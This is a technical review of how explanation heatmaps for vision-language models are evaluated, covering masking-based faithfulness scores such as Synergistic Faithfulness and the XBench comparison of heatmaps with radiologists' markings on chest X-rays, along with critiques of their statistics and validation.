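Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, introduced the two standard tests for image classifiers. A deletion test removes pixels from the picture, starting with those the heatmap ranks highest, and records the model's confidence in its answer after each step. If the heatmap is right, confidence falls quickly. An insertion test starts from an empty or blurred picture and adds the pixels in the same order, so confidence should rise quickly. Each score is the area under the confidence curve. Let $I_k$ be the top fraction $k$ of the picture, $I_\varnothing$ the fully masked picture, and $T$ the text, which stays in place. Then

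$$\text{deletion} = \int_0^1 f(I \setminus I_k, T)\,dk, \qquad \text{insertion} = \int_0^1 f(I_\varnothing \cup I_k, T)\,dk.$$

A good heatmap has low deletion and high insertion, and Ky and colleagues combine the two by subtracting deletion from insertion.

Petsiuk and colleagues wanted a test that doesn't depend on where people would look. If a classifier recognises a car partly by the road beneath it, deleting the road should reveal this.

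The two tests can still favour different heatmaps. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that sharply focused maps do better at deletion and spread-out maps at insertion. Results also depend on how pixels are hidden. Petsiuk and colleagues started insertion from a blurred picture, but for deletion they replaced pixels with a constant value, because a good classifier can often fill in blurred details from their surroundings.

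### When the text is enough

Suppose a VLM is asked the color of a ball that fills a tiny part of a picture. Its confidence in the answer "red" is 1 if it has the evidence it needs and 0 otherwise. A faithful heatmap ranks the ball first, so if the model needs the picture, deletion removes the evidence almost at once and insertion restores it just as quickly. If the caption "Anna with her red ball" is added and stays visible throughout the test, the model remains fully confident however much of the picture is missing.

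| Situation | Heatmap | Deletion | Insertion | Insertion minus deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No caption | Faithful | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| No caption | Random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| With caption | Faithful | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| With caption | Random | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With the caption, a perfect heatmap gets the worst possible deletion score. Ky and colleagues call this an evaluation paradox and conclude that such tests penalise faithful explainers. However, the random heatmap gets the same score, so this kind of redundancy makes explainers tie rather than putting them in the wrong order. If a fifth of the questions in a test set had such captions, every explainer's average difference would shrink by a fifth, and the ranking would stay the same.

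Ky and colleagues illustrate the paradox with the question "Is there a tennis racket?" When they hid the region that people had marked as the racket, the model's confidence barely fell. They regard the marked region as a perfect explanation and the small drop as a failure of the test. But if the model guessed "yes" from the question alone, the test correctly showed that the region mattered little to its answer.

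The direct way to identify such guesses is to run the model on each input alone, as *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) does. One dataset in that study gives each problem in two forms with the same information, so the redundancy is known in advance.

### The explainers, models and questions

Ky and colleagues compared eight explainers with random scores. Three are general methods: Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and the gradient multiplied by the input.

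Three more explainers trace the influence of input tokens through a transformer's attention layers. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) introduced attention rollout, which multiplies the attention weights of successive layers to estimate how much of each input token reaches the output. It first averages each layer's weights with the identity matrix, because a transformer layer also passes each token's existing information directly to the next layer. Grad×Rollout adds gradients to this calculation. AttnLRP extends LRP to attention layers, and *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) explains how to compute it in a single backward pass by multiplying the input by a modified gradient.

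The remaining two were designed for VLMs. LLaVA-CAM applies a smoothed form of Grad-CAM to the layers of a VLM's language model. *Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces the token activation map (TAM). TAM measures how well each image patch matches the word being explained and subtracts the activity that earlier words account for. In a caption that mentions a plate and then a fork, this keeps the plate out of the map for "fork".

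Ky and colleagues tested the explainers on LLaVA-1.5-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-3B and InternVL-3.5-2B, although their appendix lists the older InternVL2-2B in place of InternVL-3.5-2B. They used three question sets. CVBench includes tasks such as counting objects, and RePOPE asks whether an object is in the picture. MMStar has 1,500 questions that, according to *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?* (2025), most VLMs can't answer correctly without the image. The explainers had to account for a single short answer to each question, such as "Yes" or "B".

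### Two rankings that disagree

To show that the older tests are unreliable, Ky and colleagues ranked the eight explainers and the random scores twice, once by masking image patches while keeping the text, and once by masking words while keeping the image. They compared the two rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders, −1 for opposite orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. Overall, tau was −0.06 (p = 0.92).

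Nine methods form only 36 pairs, and a tau of −0.06 means the two rankings put 17 pairs in the same order and 19 in the opposite order. With so few methods, tau has to reach about 0.56 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Tau was 0.50 on MMStar (p = 0.08), which suggests moderate agreement, and 0.22 on RePOPE (p = 0.48). The overall result is therefore weak evidence that the two rankings are unrelated.

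Ky and colleagues attribute the disagreement to redundancy. Yet they chose these question sets because the designers had tried to make them unanswerable from one modality alone. The disagreement may also arise because an explainer is better at ranking image patches than words. For LLaVA-1.5 on CVBench, rollout had the second-best image-side score (0.065) and the worst text-side score (−0.224). Abnar and Zuidema warned that rollout favours early tokens in models that generate text from left to right, unless the user corrects for this.

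Some of the scores also look like noise. For Qwen2.5-VL, the image-side scores of all nine methods were between −0.005 and 0.008 on every question set. LLaVA-CAM ranked first on RePOPE and CVBench with 0.007 and 0.008, which are too low to count as much of a success. On the other two models, rollout's scores varied roughly three to four times as much between questions as those of random heatmaps, but on Qwen2.5-VL the two varied by similar amounts. A programming error that assigned heatmap values to the wrong patches would produce this pattern, since every heatmap would then rank the patches in an effectively random order, but the published results aren't enough to establish the cause.

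Results on a related model make a fault more likely. *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports image-only tests with Qwen3-VL-8B on MMStar. Insertion minus deletion was 0.18 for AttnLRP and 0.10 for rollout, compared with −0.002 for both in the benchmark by Ky and colleagues. The comparison isn't exact, because Yuan's group used a larger model and explained its whole written response rather than one letter. But their results do show that image-only tests can distinguish between explainers on these questions.

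In another anomaly on the text side, ranking words randomly scored −0.633 for LLaVA-1.5 on RePOPE. The deletion and insertion scores should roughly cancel, because the words left after deletion and the words added during insertion are both random samples. RePOPE's questions are worded very similarly, so if the program reused one random order, the object's name could have come late every time. Ky and colleagues don't discuss this result.

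### How Synergistic Faithfulness works

The new score applies the pairwise difference used in InterSHAP to the features that an explainer ranks highest. At each step, the experimenter takes the top fraction $k$ of the patches, $I_k$, and the top fraction $k$ of the words, $T_k$. For the deletion part, the model runs with both sets hidden, with only the patches hidden, with only the words hidden, and with nothing hidden:

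$$d(k) = f(I \setminus I_k, T \setminus T_k) - f(I \setminus I_k, T) - f(I, T \setminus T_k) + f(I, T).$$

The insertion part starts with everything masked. It compares the effect of revealing both sets with the effects of revealing each one:

$$s(k) = f(I_k, T_k) - f(I_k, \varnothing) - f(\varnothing, T_k) + f(\varnothing, \varnothing).$$

Here $\varnothing$ stands for a fully masked modality. Synergistic Faithfulness is the average of the two parts over all steps:

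$$F_{\text{syn}} = \frac{1}{2}\int_0^1 \big(d(k) + s(k)\big)\,dk.$$

Suppose a VLM needs both the red ball in the picture and the word "ball" in the question, and an explainer ranks these two first. Hiding them gives $d(k)$ = 0 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 1, and revealing only them gives $s(k)$ = 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, so the explainer's score is close to 1.

Ky and colleagues argue that a multimodal test should measure this joint effect, because tests on one modality ignore it. The exact Shapley interaction index is ideal in theory, but it requires running the model on every combination of patches and words. Synergistic Faithfulness needs only six runs per step plus two more, or 62 in total for ten steps.

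### The same end point for every explainer

When $k$ is 0, nothing has changed and both parts are zero. When $k$ is 1, the top fraction contains every patch and every word, so the explainer's ranking no longer matters. Both parts then equal

$$\Delta = f(I,T) - f(I,\varnothing) - f(\varnothing,T) + f(\varnothing,\varnothing).$$

Every explainer's curves therefore start at zero and end at $\Delta$, which depends only on the model, the question and the method of masking. The explainer affects only the curves' shape between these points.

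This helps explain why random heatmaps have positive scores. Suppose again that the model needs one patch and one word. In a random order, the chance that both are in the top fraction $k$ is $k^2$, and the average of $k^2$ over all steps is 1/3. A random heatmap therefore gets a third of the maximum score on average, even though it contains no information about the model.

As in the InterSHAP example, redundancy makes $\Delta$ negative. If the question stays visible and the model can answer "red" from either the picture or the caption, $\Delta$ is −1. A faithful explainer ranks the ball and the word "red" first, so its curves drop to −1 almost immediately and its score is close to −1. If an explainer ranks both last, its curves stay at zero until the end.

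The table compares these cases with a model that ignores the picture and answers from the caption. The evidence is again one small patch and one word.

| How the model answers | Faithful order | Random order | Evidence ranked last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs both | 1 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Either is enough | −1 | −0.33 | 0 |
| Uses only the text | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For the fully redundant model, the score reverses the correct order, which is worse than the tie produced by the older test. For the model that uses only the text, every explainer gets zero because there is no interaction to find, so the score doesn't separate good explanations from bad ones. Yet Ky and colleagues cite models that answer from the text as one of the main reasons for replacing the older tests.

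The negative value correctly indicates redundancy. The problem comes from ranking higher scores as better explanations. Dividing each score by its own $\Delta$ would fix the reversal in this simple example, but the result would be unstable for questions where $\Delta$ is close to zero.

Full redundancy is probably rare in these question sets, since a model can seldom guess the answer when the question is hidden. Random scores averaged above zero for every model and question set, so synergy must outweigh redundancy on average. But questions with a negative $\Delta$ can lower the scores of faithful explainers, and Ky and colleagues don't report how many there are, although $\Delta$ is the last point on their curves.

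### The Shapley index as ground truth

To validate the score, Ky and colleagues compared it on 200 questions with a Shapley interaction index, which they call the ground truth. The rank correlation was 0.92, and the score took an average of 11 seconds per question, compared with 281 for the index.

The index can't be calculated for thousands of separate patches and words, so Synergistic Faithfulness groups the features into eight "players". One player is the explainer's top patches, another is its top words, and the other six are mixed groups of the remaining patches and words. The index is a weighted average of the interaction between the top patches and the top words across all 64 combinations of the six mixed groups.

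Synergistic Faithfulness already includes two of the 64 values. The interaction is $s(k)$ when none of the six groups is visible and $d(k)$ when all of them are. Each of these values has 1/7 of the total weight in the index. The two measures also share the end point $\Delta$. Some of the correlation is therefore built in, but the agreement on the other combinations is still useful evidence that the faster score approximates the index well.

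The correlation doesn't show that a higher score means a more faithful explanation. It was 0.90 even for random heatmaps, because both measures describe how the model responds to a set of features, regardless of how an explainer chose them. The index also becomes negative when features are redundant, so comparing the two measures couldn't reveal the reversal in the previous table.

Ky and colleagues' "ground truth" is therefore only a more thorough measurement of a model whose workings remain unknown. A stronger validation would check whether explanations known to be correct score higher than wrong ones, using models like the GridVQA-X pair or simple hand-written functions.

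### Results

The table gives the average Synergistic Faithfulness across the three models. The figures after ± are standard deviations across questions.

| Explainer | CVBench | MMStar | RePOPE | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.099 | 0.128 | 0.095 | 0.102 ± 0.13 |
| Attention rollout | 0.103 | 0.133 | 0.090 | 0.101 ± 0.14 |
| Grad×Rollout | 0.110 | 0.137 | 0.081 | 0.099 ± 0.13 |
| Input × gradient | 0.092 | 0.112 | 0.083 | 0.090 ± 0.12 |
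| Integrated Gradients | 0.084 | 0.109 | 0.085 | 0.089 ± 0.12 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.075 | 0.103 | 0.083 | 0.084 ± 0.11 |
| LLaVA-CAM | 0.074 | 0.102 | 0.079 | 0.081 ± 0.11 |
| TAM | 0.082 | 0.114 | 0.070 | 0.081 ± 0.11 |
| Random scores | 0.069 | 0.096 | 0.068 | 0.073 ± 0.10 |

Random scores reached 72% of the best explainer's result. Ky and colleagues fitted a statistical model that allows for differences between questions, datasets and VLMs, and found that all the explainers were significantly better than random. The advantage was 0.029 for AttnLRP, 0.028 for rollout and 0.008 for both LLaVA-CAM and TAM. These advantages can be significant despite being much smaller than the standard deviations, because the standard deviations mostly reflect differences between questions, and every explainer was tested on the same questions. But they are too small to be much use for judging the quality of any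 single explanation.

Most of the lead comes from one VLM, as the results for MMStar show.

| Explainer | Qwen2.5-VL | LLaVA-1.5 | InternVL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.079 | 0.057 | 0.246 |
| Attention rollout | 0.078 | 0.072 | 0.249 |
| LLaVA-CAM | 0.067 | 0.056 | 0.183 |
| TAM | 0.068 | 0.048 | 0.221 |
| Random scores | 0.068 | 0.046 | 0.172 |

Random scores on InternVL were more than twice as high as any of these explainers' scores on the other two models, so scores from different VLMs aren't comparable. The gaps between explainers are also larger on InternVL, which contributed 77% of AttnLRP's total lead over random scores on MMStar and about 60% on the other two question sets. The statistical model subtracts a constant for each VLM, which doesn't equalize the gaps. The order was different for Qwen2.5-VL on RePOPE. Grad-CAM came first at 0.079, and rollout scored 0.058, below LLaVA-CAM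 and TAM and barely above random scores at 0.055.

### Why the VLM-specific methods did badly

Ky and colleagues suggest that LLaVA-CAM and TAM behave like object detectors, highlighting whatever is visually prominent. In one example, where the question is how many scarves are in the picture, both methods mainly highlight a bright red mat and a person's torso. But other examples don't favour the attention-based methods. When the question is whether a person is on a boat carrying cattle, rollout highlights machinery in the foreground. When the question is about the position of a suitcase, none of the explainers highlights the relevant objects.

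They also say that the older image-side test often ranks VLM-specific methods too highly because it rewards visual prominence. Their results for LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL contradict this. On these models, the older test already favoured rollout over both LLaVA-CAM and TAM on every question set. Rollout scored between 0.065 and 0.212, while the other two scored between −0.133 and 0.067, mostly below zero.

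The answer format puts TAM at a disadvantage. Its map for a word highlights patches whose features match that word, but no patch in a photograph of scarves should match the answer "B". Li and colleagues designed TAM for captions and expect words such as "is" and "the" to have almost empty maps. They consider masking tests invalid for models that write text, because hiding part of the input can change what the model writes, so they measured how much TAM's maps overlap with outlined objects, which is a test of plausibility. Ky and colleagues avoid the masking problem by keeping the answer fixed and measuring only its probability. They left out captioning because its fixed prompt, such as "Describe this image", makes the importance of individual words trivial. Their results therefore provide little evidence about how well TAM explains captions.

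Ky and colleagues implemented Grad-CAM as LLaVA-CAM without the smoothing, so LLaVA-CAM is hardly a separate category in this benchmark. Their conclusion about VLM-specific methods therefore depends on TAM and a smoothed version of a method they classify as classical. Published descriptions of LLaVA-CAM also differ. *MCA-LLaVA* (2025) describes it as a combination of Grad-CAM and attention maps, while Li and colleagues say it applies an existing method, Smooth Grad-CAM++.

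Rollout nearly ties for first place, but *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out that it isn't specific to the predicted class. In its standard form, it would give the same map for "yes" as for "no". *AtMan* (2023) found that rollout ignores the model's output probabilities, and that on a model that reads images and writes text it placed large false highlights on the last two image patches. A high score therefore can't be evidence that an explanation identifies what supported a particular answer.

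AttnLRP, by contrast, may have scored lower than it could have, because Ky and colleagues had to omit a special rule that its developers recommend for reducing noise in image encoders. The rule caused numerical errors. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that some early attempts to apply LRP to transformers were also incomplete because they omitted the MLP blocks. A method's rank can therefore depend as much on its implementation as on the idea behind it.

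The masking method could affect the scores of all the explainers. Ky and colleagues blur patches heavily instead of blacking them out, to avoid unnatural images, and they note that blurring preserves the general colours. If the question is "what colour is the ball?", the model may still be able to answer "red" from a blurred red ball. The score would then underestimate the ball's importance, even if the model relied on the ball and the explainer correctly identified it.

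Ky and colleagues acknowledge that their score is slower to compute than the older tests, and that they tested it only on question answering with medium-sized open models. Most of these explainers can't run on proprietary models because they need internal values that the companies don't provide.

### Masking both modalities in one test

A simpler way to handle redundancy is to hide the most important patches and words together and measure only the drop in confidence. In the caption example, this removes both the ball and the word "red", so the model can no longer answer. For all three kinds of model in the earlier example, joint insertion minus joint deletion would be 1 for the faithful order, 0 for a random order and −1 for an order that puts the evidence last. Synergistic Faithfulness already requires these model runs, because its formulas include $f(I \setminus I_k, T \setminus T_k)$ and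 $f(I_k, T_k)$.

Yuan and colleagues use a version of this test that ranks patches and words in a single list. With Qwen3-VL-8B on MMStar, joint insertion minus joint deletion was 0.31 for AttnLRP and 0.23 for rollout. AttnLRP also scored higher than rollout in their image-only test. Their own explainer, VTRACE, scored 0.40 on the joint test. Its lead needs independent confirmation because VTRACE adjusts the balance between image and text by measuring how much the response's probability falls when each is masked, which is close to what the test measures.

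A single list also tests whether an explainer gives each modality the right amount of importance. Yuan and colleagues found that existing methods ranked few image patches highly. In one case, a model correctly counted two dogs, but two earlier explainers included no image patches among their ten most important tokens. Synergistic Faithfulness can't detect such errors because it takes the same fraction from the image and the text at every step.

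Even so, joint masking doesn't replace a score for interactions. It shows that the highlighted patches and words matter together, but it can't always distinguish a model that adds their effects from one that needs the combination, because both can lose all their confidence. Image-only tests also remain in use. *Saliency-R1* (2026) applies them to Qwen2.5-VL-3B and reports clear differences between explainers on captions, although Ky and colleagues found that every explainer's image-side score was close to zero on the same model.

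## XBench: heatmaps checked against experts' markings on chest X-rays

XBench compares heatmaps with radiologists' markings of the signs of disease on real chest X-rays, whereas masking tests compare them with the model's own behaviour. *XBENCH* (Luo, Shu and colleagues, 2025) used these markings to compare seven CLIP-style VLMs. A heatmap scores well if it highlights the marked area, so its score depends on the model, the explainer and the marking together.

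### Models, pictures and heatmaps

XBench combines seven public datasets, with 12,601 cases and 36 findings. A finding is a visible sign such as an enlarged heart or fluid around a lung. Experts marked the findings with boxes in some datasets and outlines in others. Luo and colleagues test the models without further training. They write a prompt that names a finding, and the model scores how well the X-ray matches it.

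CLIP-style models encode the prompt and the image patches as vectors, and comparing the prompt's vector with each patch's vector produces a heatmap. Some of the models also have cross-attention layers, which combine the prompt with the patches, and the attention weights in these layers give another kind of heatmap.

Luo and colleagues score the heatmaps with the pointing game, Dice and IoU. For Dice, they report results with a fixed cut-off of 0.5 and with the best cut-off between 0 and 1, which can only be found using the experts' markings. Using the best cut-off instead of 0.5 raised the Dice score of DeViDe, one of the chest X-ray models, by 11.8 percentage points.

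### Scores by finding

The table shows the percentage of times the heatmap's highest point fell inside the marking on ChestX-ray14. CLIP was trained on general images and captions, BiomedCLIP on images and captions from scientific publications, and MedKLIP and CARZero on chest X-rays.

| Finding | CLIP | BiomedCLIP | MedKLIP | CARZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 20.6 | 42.5 | 81.5 | 99.3 |
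| Pneumonia | 1.7 | 12.5 | 56.7 | 75.0 |
| Infiltration (hazy area in the lung) | 11.4 | 4.9 | 51.2 | 74.8 |
| Mass | 4.7 | 7.1 | 35.3 | 65.9 |
| Effusion (fluid around the lung) | 11.1 | 0.7 | 26.1 | 60.1 |
| Atelectasis (collapsed part of a lung) | 3.3 | 2.8 | 32.8 | 50.6 |
| Pneumothorax (air between lung and chest wall) | 4.1 | 2.0 | 25.5 | 42.9 |
| Nodule (small round spot) | 2.5 | 0.0 | 11.4 | 24.1 |
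| Average | 7.4 | 9.1 | 40.1 | 61.6 |

Large, well-defined findings score best and small ones worst. Scores for diffuse findings are less consistent. For interstitial lung disease, which can spread through both lungs, CARZero scored 2% on another dataset, VinDr-CXR, while MedKLIP scored 41%.

Part of the difference between findings is due to the size of the markings alone, because a random point is more likely to fall inside a large one. Luo and colleagues don't report a score for guessing, but it can probably be inferred from their results. On the pneumonia dataset, CLIP and BiomedCLIP have exactly the same best Dice (20.20%) and IoU (11.97%), which would happen if the best cut-off for both was zero, highlighting the whole picture. The IoU would then equal the marking's average share of the picture, so a random point would hit it about 12% of the time. CLIP's pointing score was 7%, BiomedCLIP's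 13% and CARZero's 84%. The same reasoning gives a chance level of 1.6% on the separate pneumothorax dataset, where CARZero's score of 5.6% was poor but more than three times chance.

Some scores depend on very few images. All the pointing-game scores on the COVID-19 dataset are multiples of 1/32, so they probably come from 32 images. On that dataset, MedKLIP beat KAD on the pointing game (28% to 6%), but KAD had the higher Dice score (27% to 19%). On VinDr-CXR, BiomedCLIP averaged higher than CLIP (4.0% to 2.5%) only because it scored 50% on lung cysts, probably by hitting one of two images. Without lung cysts, BiomedCLIP would average 1.6% and CLIP 2.6%.

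### Good models and good explainers

The five models trained on chest X-rays averaged 31–62% on ChestX-ray14, far above CLIP and BiomedCLIP. Luo and colleagues conclude that such training improves the match between words and image regions. This is plausible, but some of the gap could come from the type of heatmap. CLIP and BiomedCLIP have no cross-attention, so their heatmaps must come from similarity, while models with cross-attention can use attention weights.

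Across the seven models, those that diagnosed more accurately also had better pointing scores ($R^2 = 0.92$). With so few models, a large gap between the general and the specialised ones could produce much of this correlation. The relation also does not hold for some individual findings. Luo and colleagues report that the models classify pneumothorax, calcification and nodules well on VinDr-CXR, but CARZero's pointing scores for them were only 33%, 26% and 38%.

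This correlation makes XBench hard to use as a test of explainers, because CLIP's low scores may only reflect its weakness at recognising disease. CLEVR-XAI avoided this problem by running ten explainers on the same accurate network. XBench would need to run several explainers on each of its models to show how much of a low score is due to the explainer.

### A low score: pneumothorax

Suppose CARZero correctly detects a pneumothorax, but its heatmap peaks outside the area the radiologist marked. The model may have recognised the condition from a chest tube, which doctors insert to drain the air around the lung. It may have used the air itself, but the explainer highlighted the wrong area. Or the radiologist may have marked only part of the pneumothorax.

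Experts' markings vary enough to affect the scores. *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (Qiu, 2026) notes that a single radiologist drew each box in ChestX-ray14 after seeing the name of the finding. In CheXlocalize, two groups of radiologists outlined the same findings with the same instructions, and one group's outlines typically covered 68% as much area as the other's. *CheXseg* (2021) reports that, for atelectasis, a model's outlines had a 156% higher IoU with the reference outlines than other radiologists' outlines did.

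The shape of the experts' marking also affects the score. A pneumothorax is often a thin strip along the edge of the lung, so a box around it includes much normal lung. CARZero's pointing score for pneumothorax was 43% on ChestX-ray14 and 33% on VinDr-CXR, which use boxes, but 18% on CheXlocalize, which uses outlines. The datasets also contain different X-rays, so the shape of the marking may not explain the whole gap.

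Luo and colleagues don't say that they scored only correct diagnoses, so some heatmaps may come from X-rays where the model missed a pneumothorax. Hiding parts of the X-ray would help tell these cases apart.

| What happened | Hide the marked area | Hide the highlighted area outside it |
|---|---|---|
| The model used a chest tube | Little change | Score for pneumothorax falls |
| The explainer misreported the evidence | Score falls | Little change |
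| The marking is incomplete | Score may fall | Score falls |
| The model missed the pneumothorax | Little change | Little change |

Hiding regions of the X-ray can't always distinguish a chest tube from an unmarked part of the pneumothorax, so a second radiologist would have to examine the highlighted area. If the model can recognise a pneumothorax from either the tube or the air, the experimenter must also hide both together.

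### A high score: an enlarged heart

CARZero's 99.3% for cardiomegaly doesn't prove that the model uses the heart to diagnose it. The heart is large and in nearly the same place on every chest X-ray, so a heatmap could highlight it just because the prompt names a heart condition, even if the model based its diagnosis on something else.

Qiu used ordinary image classifiers on the same dataset to test how much position alone contributes to the score. He turned each heatmap into a box, then moved the box to the centre of the picture or elsewhere without changing its size. For cardiomegaly, a repositioned box passed 100% of the time when passing required at least 10% of its area to lie inside the radiologist's box. This test is easier than the pointing game, but it shows that a good cardiomegaly score may mean little.

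Two standard explainers, Grad-CAM and the related class activation mapping, reliably beat the repositioned boxes on only two to four of the other seven findings. The test is difficult but not impossible, since radiologists given a similar test on CheXlocalize beat the repositioned boxes on four to seven findings out of seven or eight, depending on how Qiu compared the boxes.

The experts' marking may also be incomplete, even when a heatmap matches it almost perfectly. Doctors judge whether a heart is enlarged by comparing its width with that of the chest, so the edges of the chest are part of the evidence. A heatmap that highlights only the heart would score well without showing whether the model made this comparison.

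To test whether the model's cardiomegaly score depends on heart size, one could edit the X-ray so that the heart has a normal size and see whether the score falls. One could also use the same prompt to make heatmaps for people with normal hearts. If these look like the heatmaps for enlarged hearts, they show where the heart is but give little evidence of why the model scored a heart as enlarged.

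### Hiding the marked region

Two 2026 studies carried out such interventions on VLMs that write answers, though not on the models in XBench. In *Attention Without Grounding*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) hid small patches of an X-ray one at a time, measured how much each change weakened the model's answer, and compared the resulting map of important patches with the model's attention. On the PadChest dataset, the rank correlation was −0.10 for the medical model MedGemma-4B and −0.12 for Qwen3-VL-8B. It was 0.14 for LLaVA-RAD, but that model gave the same answer without the X-ray 99.1% of the time.

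These correlations are weak, and MedGemma's on VinDr-CXR was slightly positive, at 0.06. They support the conclusion that attention is a poor guide to what matters, but not that it consistently highlights the wrong places. In Qiu's experiments, Grad-CAM on ordinary classifiers scored higher on a similar test, but still only 0.14–0.20.

Sadanandan and Behzadan also compared the effect of hiding the whole marked box with the effect of hiding a random region of the same size. For CheXagent, a VLM specialised in chest X-rays, hiding the marked box had a clearly larger effect on VinDr-CXR, but there was no clear difference on PadChest. Expert markings can therefore match what a model uses on one dataset but not on another.

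Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, used an image editor to remove the disease from the region experts had marked. They asked six VLMs questions such as "Is there evidence of cardiomegaly in the image?" They kept a question only if the model answered it correctly, changed its answer after this edit, and did not change it after edits to the rest of the image. When the models answered directly, 1.4–20% of questions passed, depending on the model and dataset.

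The models may still have used the disease in some of the cases that didn't pass. They may have become less confident without changing their answer, or used evidence both inside and outside the marking. But many correct answers probably came from a tendency to say "yes", since every question concerned an abnormality that was present. Gemma3-4B correctly answered 85% of the questions from one dataset, ImaGenome, but only 3% passed. For MedGemma-4B, which has medical training, the figures were 58% and 20%. This supports the view that medical training makes models rely more on the marked disease.

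Xiong and colleagues then ran 11 existing explainers and their own method, MedFocus, on the questions that passed. The table shows some of the average IoU scores, in percent.

| Explainer | ImaGenome | VinDr-CXR | PadChest-GR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-weighted attention | 39.2 | 7.7 | 22.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 34.5 | 8.5 | 20.3 |
| Occlusion (hides one patch at a time) | 22.2 | 13.6 | 20.6 |
| Integrated Gradients | 11.7 | 9.4 | 13.1 |
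| MedFocus | 54.3 | 14.9 | 33.0 |

These results change how XBench's findings should be interpreted. The model's answer depended on the marked region in every case, so heatmaps that missed the region didn't do so because the model relied only on other evidence. At least some of the error must come from the explainers or from the way Xiong and colleagues converted heatmaps into boxes.

The ranking of methods is less secure. Gradient-weighted attention was the best existing method on two of the three datasets, but it covered almost 100% of the marked area, probably because it highlighted nearly the whole picture. The ranking also depends on the cut-off. When Xiong and colleagues tuned it on separate questions, the average rose from 13% to 26% for Integrated Gradients and from 20% to 26% for occlusion, which closed the gap between them. MedFocus hides whole anatomical regions, such as a lung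 or the heart, and reports the one that affects the answer most. It takes its list of regions from ImaGenome, which may contribute to its large lead on that dataset.

*Visually Irrelevant Hallucinations in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) proposes a similar test for written reports that doesn't use expert markings. A separate model locates the image region matching each phrase, and the tester disrupts that region and asks the tested model for the report again. According to the paper, the located region may be wrong or incomplete.

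### Whether the system points to the lesion

A doctor who has overlooked a small nodule benefits if the system points to it, whatever the model used to make its diagnosis. If the model relied on a chest tube instead, a heatmap that faithfully showed this would be little help in finding the nodule. XBench directly measures how well heatmaps locate such findings. Agreement with experts' markings is the right measure for this purpose, but it should not be taken as evidence of faithfulness.

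Qiu's explainer, PACE, shows how the two aims can conflict. It combines a classifier's heatmap with a map, from a separate network, of areas that look unusual compared with other X-rays. On ChestX-ray14, PACE found the marked area in 60% of cases, averaged over findings, compared with 48% for class activation mapping and 53% for Grad-CAM. But it correlated less with the patches that mattered to the classifier, at 0.15 compared with 0.22 and 0.20. Qiu therefore recommends PACE for finding the disease and class activation mapping for understanding the prediction. PACE's lead in finding the disease depends on Qiu's rule for drawing the boxes and disappears under two other reasonable rules.

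Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested whether a strange heatmap can warn doctors of a wrong diagnosis. They used two image classifiers trained at one hospital and applied at others. Grad-CAM's highest point fell inside the expert marking for 57.5% of findings with one classifier and 38.1% with the other, compared with 88.8% for radiologists. They then measured how strongly each heatmap was concentrated on the chest, which requires no expert marking. Adding this measure to the model's confidence barely improved error detection and sometimes made it worse.

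In the Vietnamese data, 57% of the first classifier's positive findings were false alarms. Keeping only the half with the highest confidence reduced this to 42%, while keeping only the half with the most concentrated heatmaps reduced it to 50%. Concentration is a crude measure of whether a heatmap looks right, because a heatmap can lie entirely on the chest and still miss the disease. A doctor who examines the highlighted spot and finds nothing wrong might still catch a false alarm, but no doctors took part in this experiment. Chapagai and colleagues cite a randomised study of clinicians in which explanations did not offset the harm done by a systematically biased model.

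## From a pass on a test model to a claim about a deployed model

Suppose a hospital uses a VLM to write chest X-ray reports and wants to check it with AttnLRP, the version of LRP for transformers. Nobody knows how the VLM reaches its conclusions, but LRP located the right objects in CLEVR-XAI's scenes. The hospital might reason as follows:

1. The explainer recovered the known answer in a test model.
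2. The deployed VLM resembles the test model in every respect on which that success depended.
3. The explainer is therefore right about the deployed VLM too.

Anyone can check the test result by rerunning the benchmark. Checking whether the test model resembles the VLM is much harder, because it requires knowing why the explainer succeeded and how the VLM works, and the hospital hoped to learn how the VLM works from the explainer.

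Integrated Gradients did well on CLEVR-XAI partly because its grey baseline matched the grey floor in the images, an advantage it loses on an X-ray. Testing it on another 100,000 CLEVR-XAI questions wouldn't have revealed this, since the images would all have had the same floor.

### What a pass and a failure show

If the ground truth is correct and the explainer works as its designers intended, a single failure refutes the claim that the explainer is right about every VLM. No number of passes can prove that claim, but the hospital only needs to know that the explainer is probably right about the hospital's VLM. A pass is stronger evidence of this when an unreliable explainer would have been less likely to pass.

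As an illustration, suppose half of all candidate explainers would be reliable on the hospital's VLM, and 95% of those pass the test.

| Share of unreliable explainers that also pass | Chance that an explainer is reliable after a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 54% | 20% |
| 10% | 90% | 5% |

If most unreliable explainers pass the test, a pass raises the probability that an explainer is reliable only slightly above the original 50%, though a failure is still informative. If most unreliable explainers fail, a pass is informative too.

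"Unreliable" here means unreliable on the hospital's VLM. An explainer that works perfectly on small networks but fails on large ones would pass any test on a small network, however strict the scoring. A benchmark therefore needs to include the conditions likely to cause errors on the deployed model.

A failure can also be limited to certain conditions. Grad-CAM's coarse grid probably caused much of its low score on CLEVR-XAI, where many objects are small. That is a reason not to use such a coarse map to find a small nodule, but the coarseness matters much less for an enlarged heart.

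### Size and free text

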